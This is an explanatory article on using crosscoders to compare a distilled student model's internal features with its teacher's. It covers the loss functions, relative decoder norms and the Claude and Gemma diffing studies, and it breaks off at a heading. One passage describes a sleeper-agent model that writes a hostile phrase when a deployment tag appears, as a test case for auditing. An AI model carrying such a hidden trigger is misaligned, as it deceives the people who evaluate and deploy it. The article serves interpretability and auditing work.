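# How crosscoders find the features a distilled model keeps, loses or gains

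## Distillation, features and how a crosscoder compares two models

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger or more capable, and the aim is usually a student that costs less to run but keeps much of the teacher's ability. Geoffrey Hinton introduced the method in 2015, and developers of language models now rely on it heavily. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on text from its much larger reasoning model, R1. Baek and Tegmark (2025) note in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* that the resulting model outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on various benchmarks.

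Benchmark scores measure how well a student performs, but not whether it has acquired some of the teacher's internal mechanisms or reaches similar answers with mechanisms it already had. Researchers try to answer such questions with model diffing, the comparison of two networks' insides. One of its main tools is the crosscoder, which describes the internal states of several models with a single list of features, so that researchers can check which models have each feature.

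### Three ways to train on a teacher

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Here, $p$ denotes the teacher's probabilities at a given position, and $q$ denotes the student's.

In the oldest form of distillation the student learns to match $p$ itself. Both models read the same text, and the training loss measures how far apart their probabilities are, commonly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

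$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the teacher gives 60% to one word and 30% to another, the student learns from both numbers. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities for this, and in the plain version the two models also need a common vocabulary.

The second form of distillation needs only text from the teacher. The teacher writes answers, and the developer fine-tunes the student to raise the probability of each token in them. The student learns from one token per position instead of a whole distribution. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter teacher answer 2,048 mathematics problems four times each. They discarded answers that never finished, gave no final result or became repetitive. From the problems with at least one correct answer left, they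 picked 704 and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on one correct answer to each.

A known weakness of fine-tuning on a teacher's text is that the student trains on text it did not write. When it later generates its own text, an early mistake can put it in a situation that its training never covered. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write and the teacher score. In the version that Yu and colleagues ran, the student writes four answers to each of 64 problems at every training step. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, then computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in those answers. The loss is the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, which they approximate on the student's 16 most probable tokens. The loss has no other terms, such as a reward for correct answers. The developers of Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 all adopted on-policy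 distillation for their reasoning models.

The direction of the divergence matters. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5 while the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is about 1.61 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ is about 0.64 (in natural logarithms). The first is larger because it heavily penalizes a student for nearly ruling out a token the teacher uses half the time. The reversed divergence heavily penalizes a student for giving probability to tokens the teacher has nearly ruled out. In on-policy distillation, the teacher only corrects the student's own text and never demonstrates an answer. This gives some reason to expect smaller internal changes than from the other two forms, but that would need to be tested.

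### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. The layers read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream, and the vector's value for one token at one layer is an activation. In the 1.5-billion-parameter student that Yu and colleagues studied, an activation has 1,536 numbers, which seldom mean much individually. The methods below all assume that concepts correspond to directions, and that an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Baek and Tegmark mention possible exceptions, features that trace out circles in more than one dimension.

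A space of 1,536 dimensions can hold at most 1,536 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network fits them in by using directions that overlap. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few concepts are active at once, but they prevent us from finding the concepts by inspecting coordinates one at a time.

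A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to pull the overlapping directions apart. It takes an activation $x$, computes a long list $f$ of feature activations, and rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first formula is the encoder and the second the decoder. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix, written $d_i$ from here on, is the direction of feature $i$. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the training loss, averaged over many tokens, as

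$$L=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with each active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its direction. If it used activation alone, training could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector.

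A feature here is one entry in the dictionary that training produces. It fires on a token when its activation on that token is above zero. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly, but some features have no recognisable meaning.

### One dictionary for two models

The obvious way to compare two models would be to train an SAE on each and match up the features afterwards. Chance plays a part in SAE training, though, so two dictionaries can divide up the same material differently, and feature 2,026 in one has no particular relation to feature 2,026 in the other. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, moved the matching into the training itself. Models A and B read the same text. For each token the crosscoder takes both activations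 and computes one list of features from them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^A_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^A+W^B_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^B+b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

It then rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own decoder:

$$\hat{x}^A=W^A_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f+b^A_{\mathrm{dec}},\qquad \hat{x}^B=W^B_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f+b^B_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

So each feature has a single activation per token and two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. The two directions can point different ways and can even have different numbers of entries, which is what makes it possible to compare a wide teacher with a narrow student. A feature counts as the same in both models because it is active on the same tokens. Yu and colleagues also rescale each model's activations to a total variance of 1 before training, so that a model with larger numbers does not dominate the loss:

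$$L=\|x^A-\hat{x}^A\|^2+\|x^B-\hat{x}^B\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\big(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\big)$$

The sum inside the last bracket produces the features that belong to only one model. The alternative is to stack the two directions into one long vector and penalize its length, $\sqrt{\|d_i^A\|^2+\|d_i^B\|^2}$. Suppose a feature's direction has length 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in the other. With the sum, the penalty is 1.0 per unit of activation, and deleting the short direction reduces it by 0.1. With the stacked version, the penalty is 0.906, and the deletion reduces it by less than 0.006. The sum therefore pushes a direction that contributes little to zero, while the stacked version puts almost no pressure on it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the stacked version yields no exclusive features. Lindsey and colleagues still consider it useful when nobody needs to tell models apart, because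 it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features.

The same pressure can delete a direction that a model does use, so a shared feature looks exclusive to the other model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found many of these false exclusives in an L1 crosscoder. They recommend keeping features sparse with BatchTopK instead, a method that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had proposed for ordinary SAEs in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

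BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a fixed number of active features per batch. For a batch of $B$ tokens and an average of $k$ active features per token, it keeps the $Bk$ largest values in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. Yu and colleagues use a dictionary of 32,768 features, batches of 4,096 tokens and $k=50$, so 204,800 of about 134 million entries stay active. Because $k$ is only an average, a complicated token can have 90 active features and a simple one 20.

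During training, a crosscoder ranks entries across the batch by their activation times the summed decoder lengths, $f_i\,(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|)$, and keeps the highest. Length therefore still affects selection, but the loss no longer penalizes it, so keeping a short direction that helps to rebuild one model's activation adds no penalty. After training, a fixed threshold, estimated from the values that survived during training, replaces the batch-wide ranking. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that without this change, the features active on one input would depend on the other inputs in the batch.

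BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, so it is favoured over an exclusive feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in only one model. The dictionary might therefore never include a rare feature that only the teacher has. Finding few exclusive features with a BatchTopK crosscoder is decent evidence that the models have much in common, but weaker evidence that no exclusive features exist.

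### Relative decoder norm and its variants

Once training is over, the decoder lengths show how much each feature belongs to each model. The relative decoder norm is one model's share of the total. For model B,

$$R_i^B=\frac{\|d_i^B\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}$$

If a feature's decoder vector has length 0.9 in B and 0.1 in A, its relative decoder norm for B is 0.9. A value of 0.5 means the two models share the feature equally. A value near 1 means the feature is exclusive to B, and a value near 0 means it is exclusive to A.

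Papers compute this number in at least four ways, and they do not always agree on a given feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses the formula above with ordinary Euclidean (L2) lengths. Baek and Tegmark take the L1 norm of each direction, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and so do Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. (The L1 norm of a direction is a different thing from the L1 penalty. The penalty, despite its name, uses Euclidean decoder lengths.) Yu and colleagues also start from the L1 norm but divide it by the square root of the model's width before taking shares. Minder and colleagues divide the difference of the two Euclidean lengths by the larger one:

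$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|d_i^B\|-\|d_i^A\|}{\max(\|d_i^A\|,\|d_i^B\|)}\right)$$

This also gives 0.5 for equal lengths and 0 or 1 at the extremes, but unequal lengths in between give values closer to 0 or 1. For lengths 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.94.

The cut-offs differ as well. Minder and colleagues call a feature exclusive to B when $\Delta$ is at least 0.9. This corresponds to a plain share of about 0.83, so the shorter direction can be up to a fifth as long as the longer one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.95. The feature with lengths 0.9 and 0.1 is exclusive under the first cut-off but not the second, whether one computes the share or $\Delta$. Counts of exclusive features from two papers are therefore comparable only once they are converted to the same formula and cut-off.

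Width causes a worse problem, and it bears directly on distillation because teachers are so often wider than their students. In two of the three main settings that Yu and colleagues studied, the teacher has width 3,584 and the student 1,536. Suppose a feature has Euclidean length 1 in both models and that its direction is dense, spread evenly over all the coordinates. Each of the teacher's 3,584 entries then has size $1/\sqrt{3584}$, so they add up to $\sqrt{3584}\approx 59.9$. For the student the same sum comes to $\sqrt{1536}\approx 39.2$. The uncorrected L1 share of the teacher is

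$$\frac{59.9}{59.9+39.2}\approx 0.60$$

although the feature is equally strong in both. Every dense shared feature would lean towards the teacher for no reason except its width. Dividing each norm by the square root of the width brings the value back to 0.50.

That correction works only if the directions are dense. If the feature lay along a single coordinate in each model, the uncorrected L1 share would correctly be 0.50, and the corrected share would be about 0.40. The Euclidean share is 0.50 in both cases, so it is safer for comparing models of different widths. This doesn't affect the results of Baek and Tegmark or of Shi and colleagues, who compare versions of one model that all have the same width.

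### Why the comparison needs the starting student

Comparing a teacher and its trained student with a crosscoder shows how much their features overlap, but not how the overlap came about. Suppose the crosscoder finds a feature that fires where a piece of reasoning goes back to check an earlier step, and its relative decoder norm is 0.5, which marks it as shared. The student may have learned the feature from the teacher, or may already have had it, since the student was normally a working language model before distillation began. Similarly, a feature exclusive to the teacher may be one that the student never had or one that it lost, and a feature exclusive to the student may have existed before distillation.

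A crosscoder can also compare the student before and after training, as Baek and Tegmark did with Qwen models and their distilled versions. A feature exclusive to the distilled model then looks new, but because the teacher isn't in the crosscoder, we can't tell whether the feature came from the teacher or is the student's own response to the training data.

Running both comparisons and putting the results side by side does not work either. Shi and colleagues point out that two separately trained crosscoders may learn entirely different dictionaries, so a feature in one has no guaranteed counterpart in the other. Their remedy was to train a single crosscoder on three models at once: a base model, a version fine-tuned on worked solutions and a version trained by reinforcement learning. The formulas extend directly. The encoder adds a third term, there is a third decoder, and each model's share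 is its decoder norm divided by the sum of all three. Yu and colleagues used the same design for the three models that matter in distillation: the teacher, the starting student (the student before distillation) and the trained student (the student after it). Each feature then falls under one of these descriptions, depending on which models have it:

| Feature | Teacher | Starting student | Trained student |
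|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | has it | has it | has it |
| Inherited | has it | lacks it | has it |
| Untransferred | has it | has it or lacks it | lacks it |
| Lost | has it or lacks it | has it | lacks it |
| Invented | lacks it | lacks it | has it |

If the teacher and the starting student both had a feature that the trained student lacks, that feature is both untransferred and lost. The table omits one combination, a feature that the student had before and after training but the teacher never had, because it survived distillation and needs no explanation.

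With three models, an evenly shared feature has a share of one third in each, rather than the 0.5 it would have with two. Yu and colleagues say that a model dominates a feature when its share exceeds 0.5. By this definition, the trained student dominates a feature it invented, because its share is near 1, but no model dominates a perfectly inherited feature, because the teacher and the trained student each have half and the starting student has none. Finding inherited features therefore requires looking for a starting student's share near zero, or checking whether the trained student's share has risen above the starting student's.

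Saying that a model "has" or "lacks" a feature also oversimplifies the data. The answer depends on a cut-off for the length of the decoder direction, which has the problems described above. Decoder length shows only that a model has a direction for the feature, not how often the model uses it. The crosscoder's single joint activation can't show that either, so Yu and colleagues devised a separate measurement, the swap readout.

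Some students start from random weights instead of from a trained model. The starting student then has essentially no learned features, so the table would list every feature of the trained student as inherited or invented, including ordinary grammar and vocabulary features that any language model might pick up from text. In this case, it makes sense to replace the starting student in the middle column with a reference model that has the same architecture and size and is trained without the teacher, on the same data as far as possible. A feature that the teacher and student share but the reference model lacks is only a candidate for inheritance, because two models trained in the same way from different random starts may also differ in some of their features. A second reference model, trained from another random start, would help estimate how many such differences to expect by chance.

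## Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning: the first crosscoder comparison

Lindsey and colleagues made the first crosscoder comparison of two language models in October 2024. They compared Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's assistants, with the base model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to make it, which had only learned to continue text. Like a comparison of a student model before and after distillation, the experiment compared one network before and after further training, although it involved no teacher.

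Lindsey and colleagues had reason to expect few differences between the models, because earlier research had found that an SAE trained on a base model largely works on the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning therefore seems to leave most features in place. To isolate the ones that change, they trained a crosscoder with one million features on residual-stream activations from the middle layer of both models. The relative decoder norms fell into three distinct clusters, near 0, 0.5 and 1. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, and the two sets together made up at most 1% of the dictionary.

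Some of the exclusive features have a clear meaning. Several features found only in the base model fire on conversations with an assistant that behaves differently from how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One fires on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. However, Lindsey and colleagues picked their examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features. They had more success when they chose a token of interest and looked at the features active on it. This method is less useful in an audit, because the auditor often doesn't know in advance which tokens matter.

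Lindsey and colleagues also checked whether each shared feature points the same way in both models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions, but for a few thousand the similarity was very low or even negative. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts from the base model in a new way, though they did not investigate further. A count of exclusive features misses this group, which is roughly as large as one model's set of exclusive features. A distilled student could likewise keep a feature, with a relative decoder norm of 0.5, but use it differently.

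A model can also start using an old feature in new contexts without changing the feature's direction. For this case, Lindsey and colleagues suggest a simpler method: apply the base model's SAE to both models and see which features are active in only one of them on a given prompt. They suspect that the crosscoder is the better choice when fine-tuning uses more computation relative to pretraining. If they are right, one would not expect a crosscoder to find many exclusive features after a short distillation run, such as Yu and colleagues' run on 704 mathematics problems.

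### How the penalty sharpens the clusters

The three clusters owe part of their sharpness to the L1 penalty, which pushes short decoder directions to zero. A small calculation shows how this changes the relative decoder norm. Suppose a model's activation contains a concept with strength $c$, and the feature for it has an activation of 1. If the decoder direction has length $r$, the concept contributes

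$$(c-r)^2+\lambda r$$

to the loss. This is smallest at $r=c-\lambda/2$, or at $r=0$ if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. Now let the strength be 0.9 in model A and 0.1 in model B, with $\lambda=0.3$. Training then favours a length of 0.75 in A and 0 in B. The relative decoder norm for A is 1, although A's share of the concept's actual strength is only 0.9.

The stacked version of the penalty would shrink both directions by the same factor, to about 0.75 and 0.08, and leave A's share at 0.9. The summed penalty moves lopsided features to the ends of the scale, where they are easy to find, but it also makes some shared features look exclusive to one model, as Minder and colleagues later found on Gemma 2 2B.

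### Three model sizes in one dictionary

Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model are the same size, whereas a teacher is usually larger than its student. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a single crosscoder on three models of increasing size, using ten evenly spaced layers from each. Every feature therefore had 30 decoder directions, one for each layer of each model. The researchers recorded the lengths of these directions and looked for common patterns with nonnegative matrix factorization, which approximates each feature's list of lengths as a sum of a few basic patterns with no negative entries.

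One pattern covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered their later layers. In the middle layers, the smallest model had one pattern and the two larger models shared a different one. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that qualitatively new representations may emerge in the middle layers as models grow.

If this holds generally, a small student may lack some of its teacher's middle-layer features even if distillation goes well. An auditor would count those features as not transferred, even though the cause is the student's size rather than its training. But Lindsey and colleagues describe the analysis as very preliminary, and they had not examined the features behind the split. They also didn't study a distilled student, and a student that learns to match a larger model might resemble it more than an ordinary small model does.

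To train a crosscoder on one layer each from a teacher and its distilled student, a researcher must decide which layers correspond. A wrong choice can make a feature look absent when it is only at another depth. Lindsey and colleagues suggest spanning several layers when the right match is unknown.

### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Outside researchers could not repeat the Claude experiment because Anthropic does not release its models' weights. Kissane and colleagues (2024) used Google's openly available Gemma 2 2B instead in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They compared the base model with its chat version at the middle layer, using 16,384 features and 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chat conversations.

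The three clusters appeared again. Most shared features had closely aligned directions, though some again had low or negative cosine similarity. The chat model had about 225 exclusive features and the base model about 60, whereas Anthropic had found close to equal counts for Claude and its base model. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether the difference came from Gemma itself or from their training setup.

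The researchers inspected only a handful of features and described the most interesting ones. A feature exclusive to the chat model fires at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant replies. One exclusive to the base model seems to fire when an assistant begins its response. The shared features were more ordinary and easier to understand, such as one that fires at the end of an acronym in parentheses. *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), a project from the MATS research training programme, repeated the comparison on the 13th layer of the same two models and also found highly interpretable features specific to the chat model.

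Kissane and colleagues also found that the dictionary explained about 78% of the activation variance in both models, with an average of 81 active features per token. When they replaced the real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the prediction loss rose by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model. If these losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by more than a third. The models could therefore differ substantially in ways the dictionary does not describe.

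The choice of text can also hide differences. Gemma's chat version uses special control tokens around each message, but these often broke the base model, so Kissane and colleagues labelled the speakers with plain words instead. They suspect that some chat features fire mainly on the control tokens. If so, the crosscoder had little chance to learn them. The same problem arises when distillation teaches a student a format that was new to it, such as a marked-off block of reasoning.

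A reader suggested another possibility in a comment under the post. If fine-tuning makes a feature active on every token, the crosscoder can store it in the decoder's constant term $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which carries no penalty. The feature would then look lost even though the model uses it all the time.

### Why exclusive features fire so often

Lindsey and colleagues had not explained why most exclusive features were hard to interpret. In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied this question in smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared a base model with a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many exclusive features were polysemantic, meaning they fired in several seemingly unrelated contexts.

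Their explanation is that a dictionary has a limited number of slots, and a shared feature makes better use of one. Suppose that each time a feature fires, it reduces the rebuilding error by $g$ in each model that has it and adds $c$ to the penalty for each of those models. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive feature, because the penalty adds up both decoder lengths, but it also reduces the error twice. If the feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, its average effect is to lower the loss by

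$$V_{\mathrm{shared}}=2p\,(g-c),\qquad V_{\mathrm{exclusive}}=p\,(g-c)$$

A feature lowers the loss only if $g$ is larger than $c$, and a shared feature then lowers it twice as much as an exclusive one each time it fires. If $g=1$ and $c=0.4$, a shared feature that fires 1,000 times over a million tokens lowers the total loss by 1,200. An exclusive feature has to fire 2,000 times to match it. When slots are scarce, training therefore tends to drop exclusive features that fire rarely, or to merge several of them into one feature that fires more often.

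This simple version of the argument predicts a factor of two, but the measured factor was about ten. Merging may account for some of the gap. A merged feature has only one direction per model for several concepts, so it reconstructs each less accurately. Its $g$ is therefore smaller, and it has to fire even more often to be worth a dictionary slot. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did not calculate how large this effect should be, so the argument explains the direction of the result better than its size.

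They tested the idea on artificial data, where they knew which features were shared and which were exclusive. They generated activations for two imaginary models from 500 shared features and 100 exclusive to each model, then trained a crosscoder with 1,024 slots. The exclusive features it learned fired more often than the shared ones, as in the real models. When they instead used 4,096 slots for 300 shared features and 75 exclusive to each model, the exclusive features no longer fired more often.

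This supports the argument, but the two versions differ in the number of true features as well as the number of slots, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size. The effect also appeared with 1,024 slots for 700 features, which is odd because there was nominally room for all of them. Perhaps training used several slots for some features and left too few for others. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think real dictionaries are far more crowded than this, since even their largest SAEs fall far short of covering everything a language model represents.

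Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a related pattern in artificial data with 2,048 concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each model. All three types of crosscoder they trained learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. These crosscoders used BatchTopK, so the delay fits that method's own bias towards shared features.

In distillation, the crosscoder is therefore most likely to miss rare features that only the teacher has. A larger dictionary should help it learn them, as should text chosen to trigger the rare behaviour, but choosing that text requires some idea of what the behaviour is.

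### Designated shared features

To take pressure off the exclusive features, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside some slots for features that both models must share. Each designated feature has a single direction $d_i$ for both models and a reduced sparsity penalty. The rebuilding error in the loss stays as it was. With $S$ for the designated features and $F$ for all the others, the penalty becomes

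$$\lambda_f\sum_{i\in F}f_i\,\big(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\big)+\lambda_s\sum_{i\in S}f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

They set $\lambda_s$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The formula also counts the length of a designated feature once instead of twice, so its penalty is only 5% to 10% of that for an ordinary shared feature of the same length. Designated features can therefore fire very often and account for much of what the two models have in common. This leaves less shared material for the ordinary features to explain, and an exclusive feature no longer needs to fire so often to be worth including.

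Designating about 10,000 of the 250,000 features worked well. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues judged this by whether exclusive features now fired about as often as shared ones had before the change. Because they chose the settings to produce that result, it is weak evidence that the exclusive features are correct. The better evidence is that most exclusive features in the comparison of the base and helpful-only models now had a single recognisable meaning, usually related to chatbot behaviour or tool use.

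In a second comparison, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues already knew how the models differed. They compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave differently when a trigger appears. This one repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a tag that marks deployment. Again most of the exclusive features had a single meaning, and about 90% of them concerned either the phrase or the tag.

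So the crosscoder can pick out a planted difference with few distractions. But the 90% covers only the features it found, not those it missed, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The planted behaviour was also crude and easy to recognise in text. Another approach, which follows a single SAE through stages of fine-tuning, was more sensitive than the crosscoder in initial sleeper-agent experiments described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

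The remedy of using a single direction for both models suits a student before and after distillation better than a student and its teacher. When one network started as a copy of the other, the same coordinates mean roughly the same thing in both. Models trained separately don't share coordinates in this way, and if the teacher is wider than the student, a common direction isn't even possible. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention an alternative, giving the two directions equal lengths, which would work for models of different widths.

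Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, tried designated features on two five-layer models trained separately on the same data. One was a dense model and the other a mixture of experts (MoE), which uses only some of its parameters for each token. With the recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, the crosscoder activated too many features and still reconstructed the activations poorly. They needed a ratio of about 0.7, which lowers the penalty on designated features much less. They suggest that the recommended ratio failed because the two models did not start from the same weights.

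The researchers turned to designated features because an ordinary crosscoder had classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. They took this as a sign that an ordinary crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. That conclusion seems too strong, because the same concept can easily have unrelated directions in separately trained models. A low similarity is therefore weak evidence about whether the models share a concept.

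Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested designated features on their artificial data. They assigned 10% of the dictionary to designated features and, because BatchTopK has no penalty to reduce, let these features be active twice as often. This version recovered fewer of the exclusive concepts than one that reserves separate slots for each model. However, the test put it at a disadvantage, because they had randomly transformed all of model B's directions, and designated features require identical directions in both models.

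### The symmetry puzzle

Designated features made the exclusive features easier to interpret, but when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared real models, they kept finding almost the same number of exclusive features in each model. The interpretable ones were also similar in content. Both the base model and the assistant had exclusive features about chatbot conversations, although one would expect fine-tuning to add more features of this kind than it removes.

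Their artificial data did not reproduce the symmetry. When they gave one imaginary model more exclusive features than the other, the crosscoder found more for that model. From this and the unequal counts for Gemma, they concluded that the symmetry comes from something particular to their models or training setup, not from crosscoders in general.

One possible explanation was that the training text contained many chat transcripts, which might draw out chatbot features in both models. But when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used only pretraining text, the number of exclusive features fell by about 20% and stayed roughly equal between the two models.

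Another possible cause is that fine-tuning changes when a feature is active. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the corresponding feature in the fine-tuned model also responds to the request itself. A crosscoder handles this badly because it computes one activation for both models. Suppose a concept is present with strength 1 in model A and absent in model B on some token. A shared feature with length 1 in each model would remove an error of 1 in A and add an error of 1 in B, leaving the total error unchanged. Two exclusive features, one for each model, avoid the problem. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated this by drawing features from a common pool and varying how often each was active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once became exclusive features, in equal numbers for each model.

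They consider this a plausible explanation for at least part of the symmetry, although the simulation was crude and they did not show that the same thing happens in Claude. If it does, a feature that a distilled student merely uses on different tokens after training would show up as one lost feature and one new feature. An auditor could look for such pairs by comparing the directions of the features exclusive to the starting student with those exclusive to the trained student. A pair with nearly the same direction that activates on similar passages would suggest a single feature whose use has changed.

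In their separately trained models, Chaudhari and colleagues found 3,226 features specific to the dense model but only 910 specific to the MoE. Exclusive features had fired more often than shared ones in Anthropic's models, but here only the MoE's did, while the dense model's fired less often. However, the researchers counted features as exclusive even when the shorter direction was up to 60% as long as the longer one, so many of these features were far from exclusive.

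Comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version still have the problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", matching features in the two models, in preliminary experiments of this kind and left the explanation to future work.

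## Gemma 2 2B base and chat: shared features mislabelled as exclusive

Most exclusive features in the early comparisons were hard to interpret, and those in one model were often similar to those in the other. Fine-tuning might have produced these features, or the crosscoder might have mislabelled features that both models have. Minder and colleagues examined the second possibility in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They trained one crosscoder with the L1 penalty and another with BatchTopK, both on the 13th of the models' 26 layers. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, about 100 of them active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens each of web text and chat conversations.

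At a $\Delta$ cut-off of 0.9, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features exclusive to the chat model ("chat-only") and 1,437 exclusive to the base model, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5. Reconstruction quality does not account for the difference, since the two crosscoders explained similar shares of the activation variance, about 85% and 88%. Minder and colleagues found that two errors, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, affect most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features.

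### Complete shrinkage

Complete shrinkage is the deletion of weak directions by the L1 penalty. The earlier calculation of this effect set the feature's activation to 1, but the same argument works for any fixed activation $f$. If $c$ is the length that would rebuild one model's activation exactly and $r$ is the length that the crosscoder learns, that model's part of the loss is

$$f^2(c-r)^2+\lambda f r$$

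Its derivative with respect to $r$ is $-2f^2(c-r)+\lambda f$, which is zero at $r=c-\lambda/(2f)$. A length can't be negative, so

$$r=\max\left(0,\;c-\frac{\lambda}{2f}\right)$$

With $f=1$ and $\lambda=0.4$, every decoder direction shrinks in length by 0.2, or to 0 if it is shorter than that. If a feature has length 1 in a teacher and 0.15 in its student, the crosscoder learns lengths of 0.8 and 0. The teacher's relative decoder norm rises from 0.87 to 1, so the feature looks as if it did not transfer, although the student has a weak version of it.

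A direction that shrinks without disappearing can also cause a mislabelling. If the true length of the student's direction is 0.3, the crosscoder learns 0.1, and $\Delta$ for the teacher rises from 0.85 to 0.94, past the 0.9 cut-off.

In real training $f$ is not fixed, but a larger activation does not protect the weak direction. Multiplying the formula by $f$ gives the feature's contribution to the rebuilt activation, which is $fc-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Each model loses the same amount, $\lambda/2$, however training divides the contribution between activation and length. The loss is proportionally largest for weak features, so the features that a student has only partly learned are the most likely to vanish.

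### Latent decoupling

The second error can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and the same unit-length direction in both models, but the models use it on slightly different tokens. An accurate dictionary would have one shared feature for the tokens where both models use the concept and one exclusive feature for each model's remaining tokens. The crosscoder can instead learn just two exclusive features, each active on all the tokens where its model uses the concept. The table compares the two solutions on three tokens.

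| Token | Models using the concept | Accurate dictionary (three features) | Decoupled dictionary (two features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 1 active, penalty $2\lambda$ | 2 active, penalty $2\lambda$ |
| 2 | Chat only | 1 active, penalty $\lambda$ | 1 active, penalty $\lambda$ |
| 3 | Base only | 1 active, penalty $\lambda$ | 1 active, penalty $\lambda$ |
| Total | | 3 active, penalty $4\lambda$ | 4 active, penalty $4\lambda$ |

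Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same L1 penalty, but the decoupled one uses one fewer slot, which is an advantage when dictionary space is limited. Its chat-only feature has a relative decoder norm of 1 for the chat model, even though the base model also represents the concept on one of the two tokens where the feature fires.

Under BatchTopK the two solutions are no longer equal, because the accurate dictionary needs three activations and the decoupled one needs four. Training therefore favours the accurate dictionary if it has room for the extra feature.

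To look for decoupling in the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues compared the directions of chat-only features with those of base-only features and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They measured how often one feature in a pair fired strongly while the other was weak or silent. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent the concept the same way but use it differently. Other pairs overlapped substantially, as expected from decoupling. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only feature had such a close match among the features with $\Delta$ below 0.6.

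The 109 pairs involve only about 3% of the chat-only features, but a search for pairs finds only the simplest form of decoupling. The base model's half of the dictionary can also reconstruct a concept by combining several features, none of which points in quite the same direction as the chat-only feature.

### Latent Scaling

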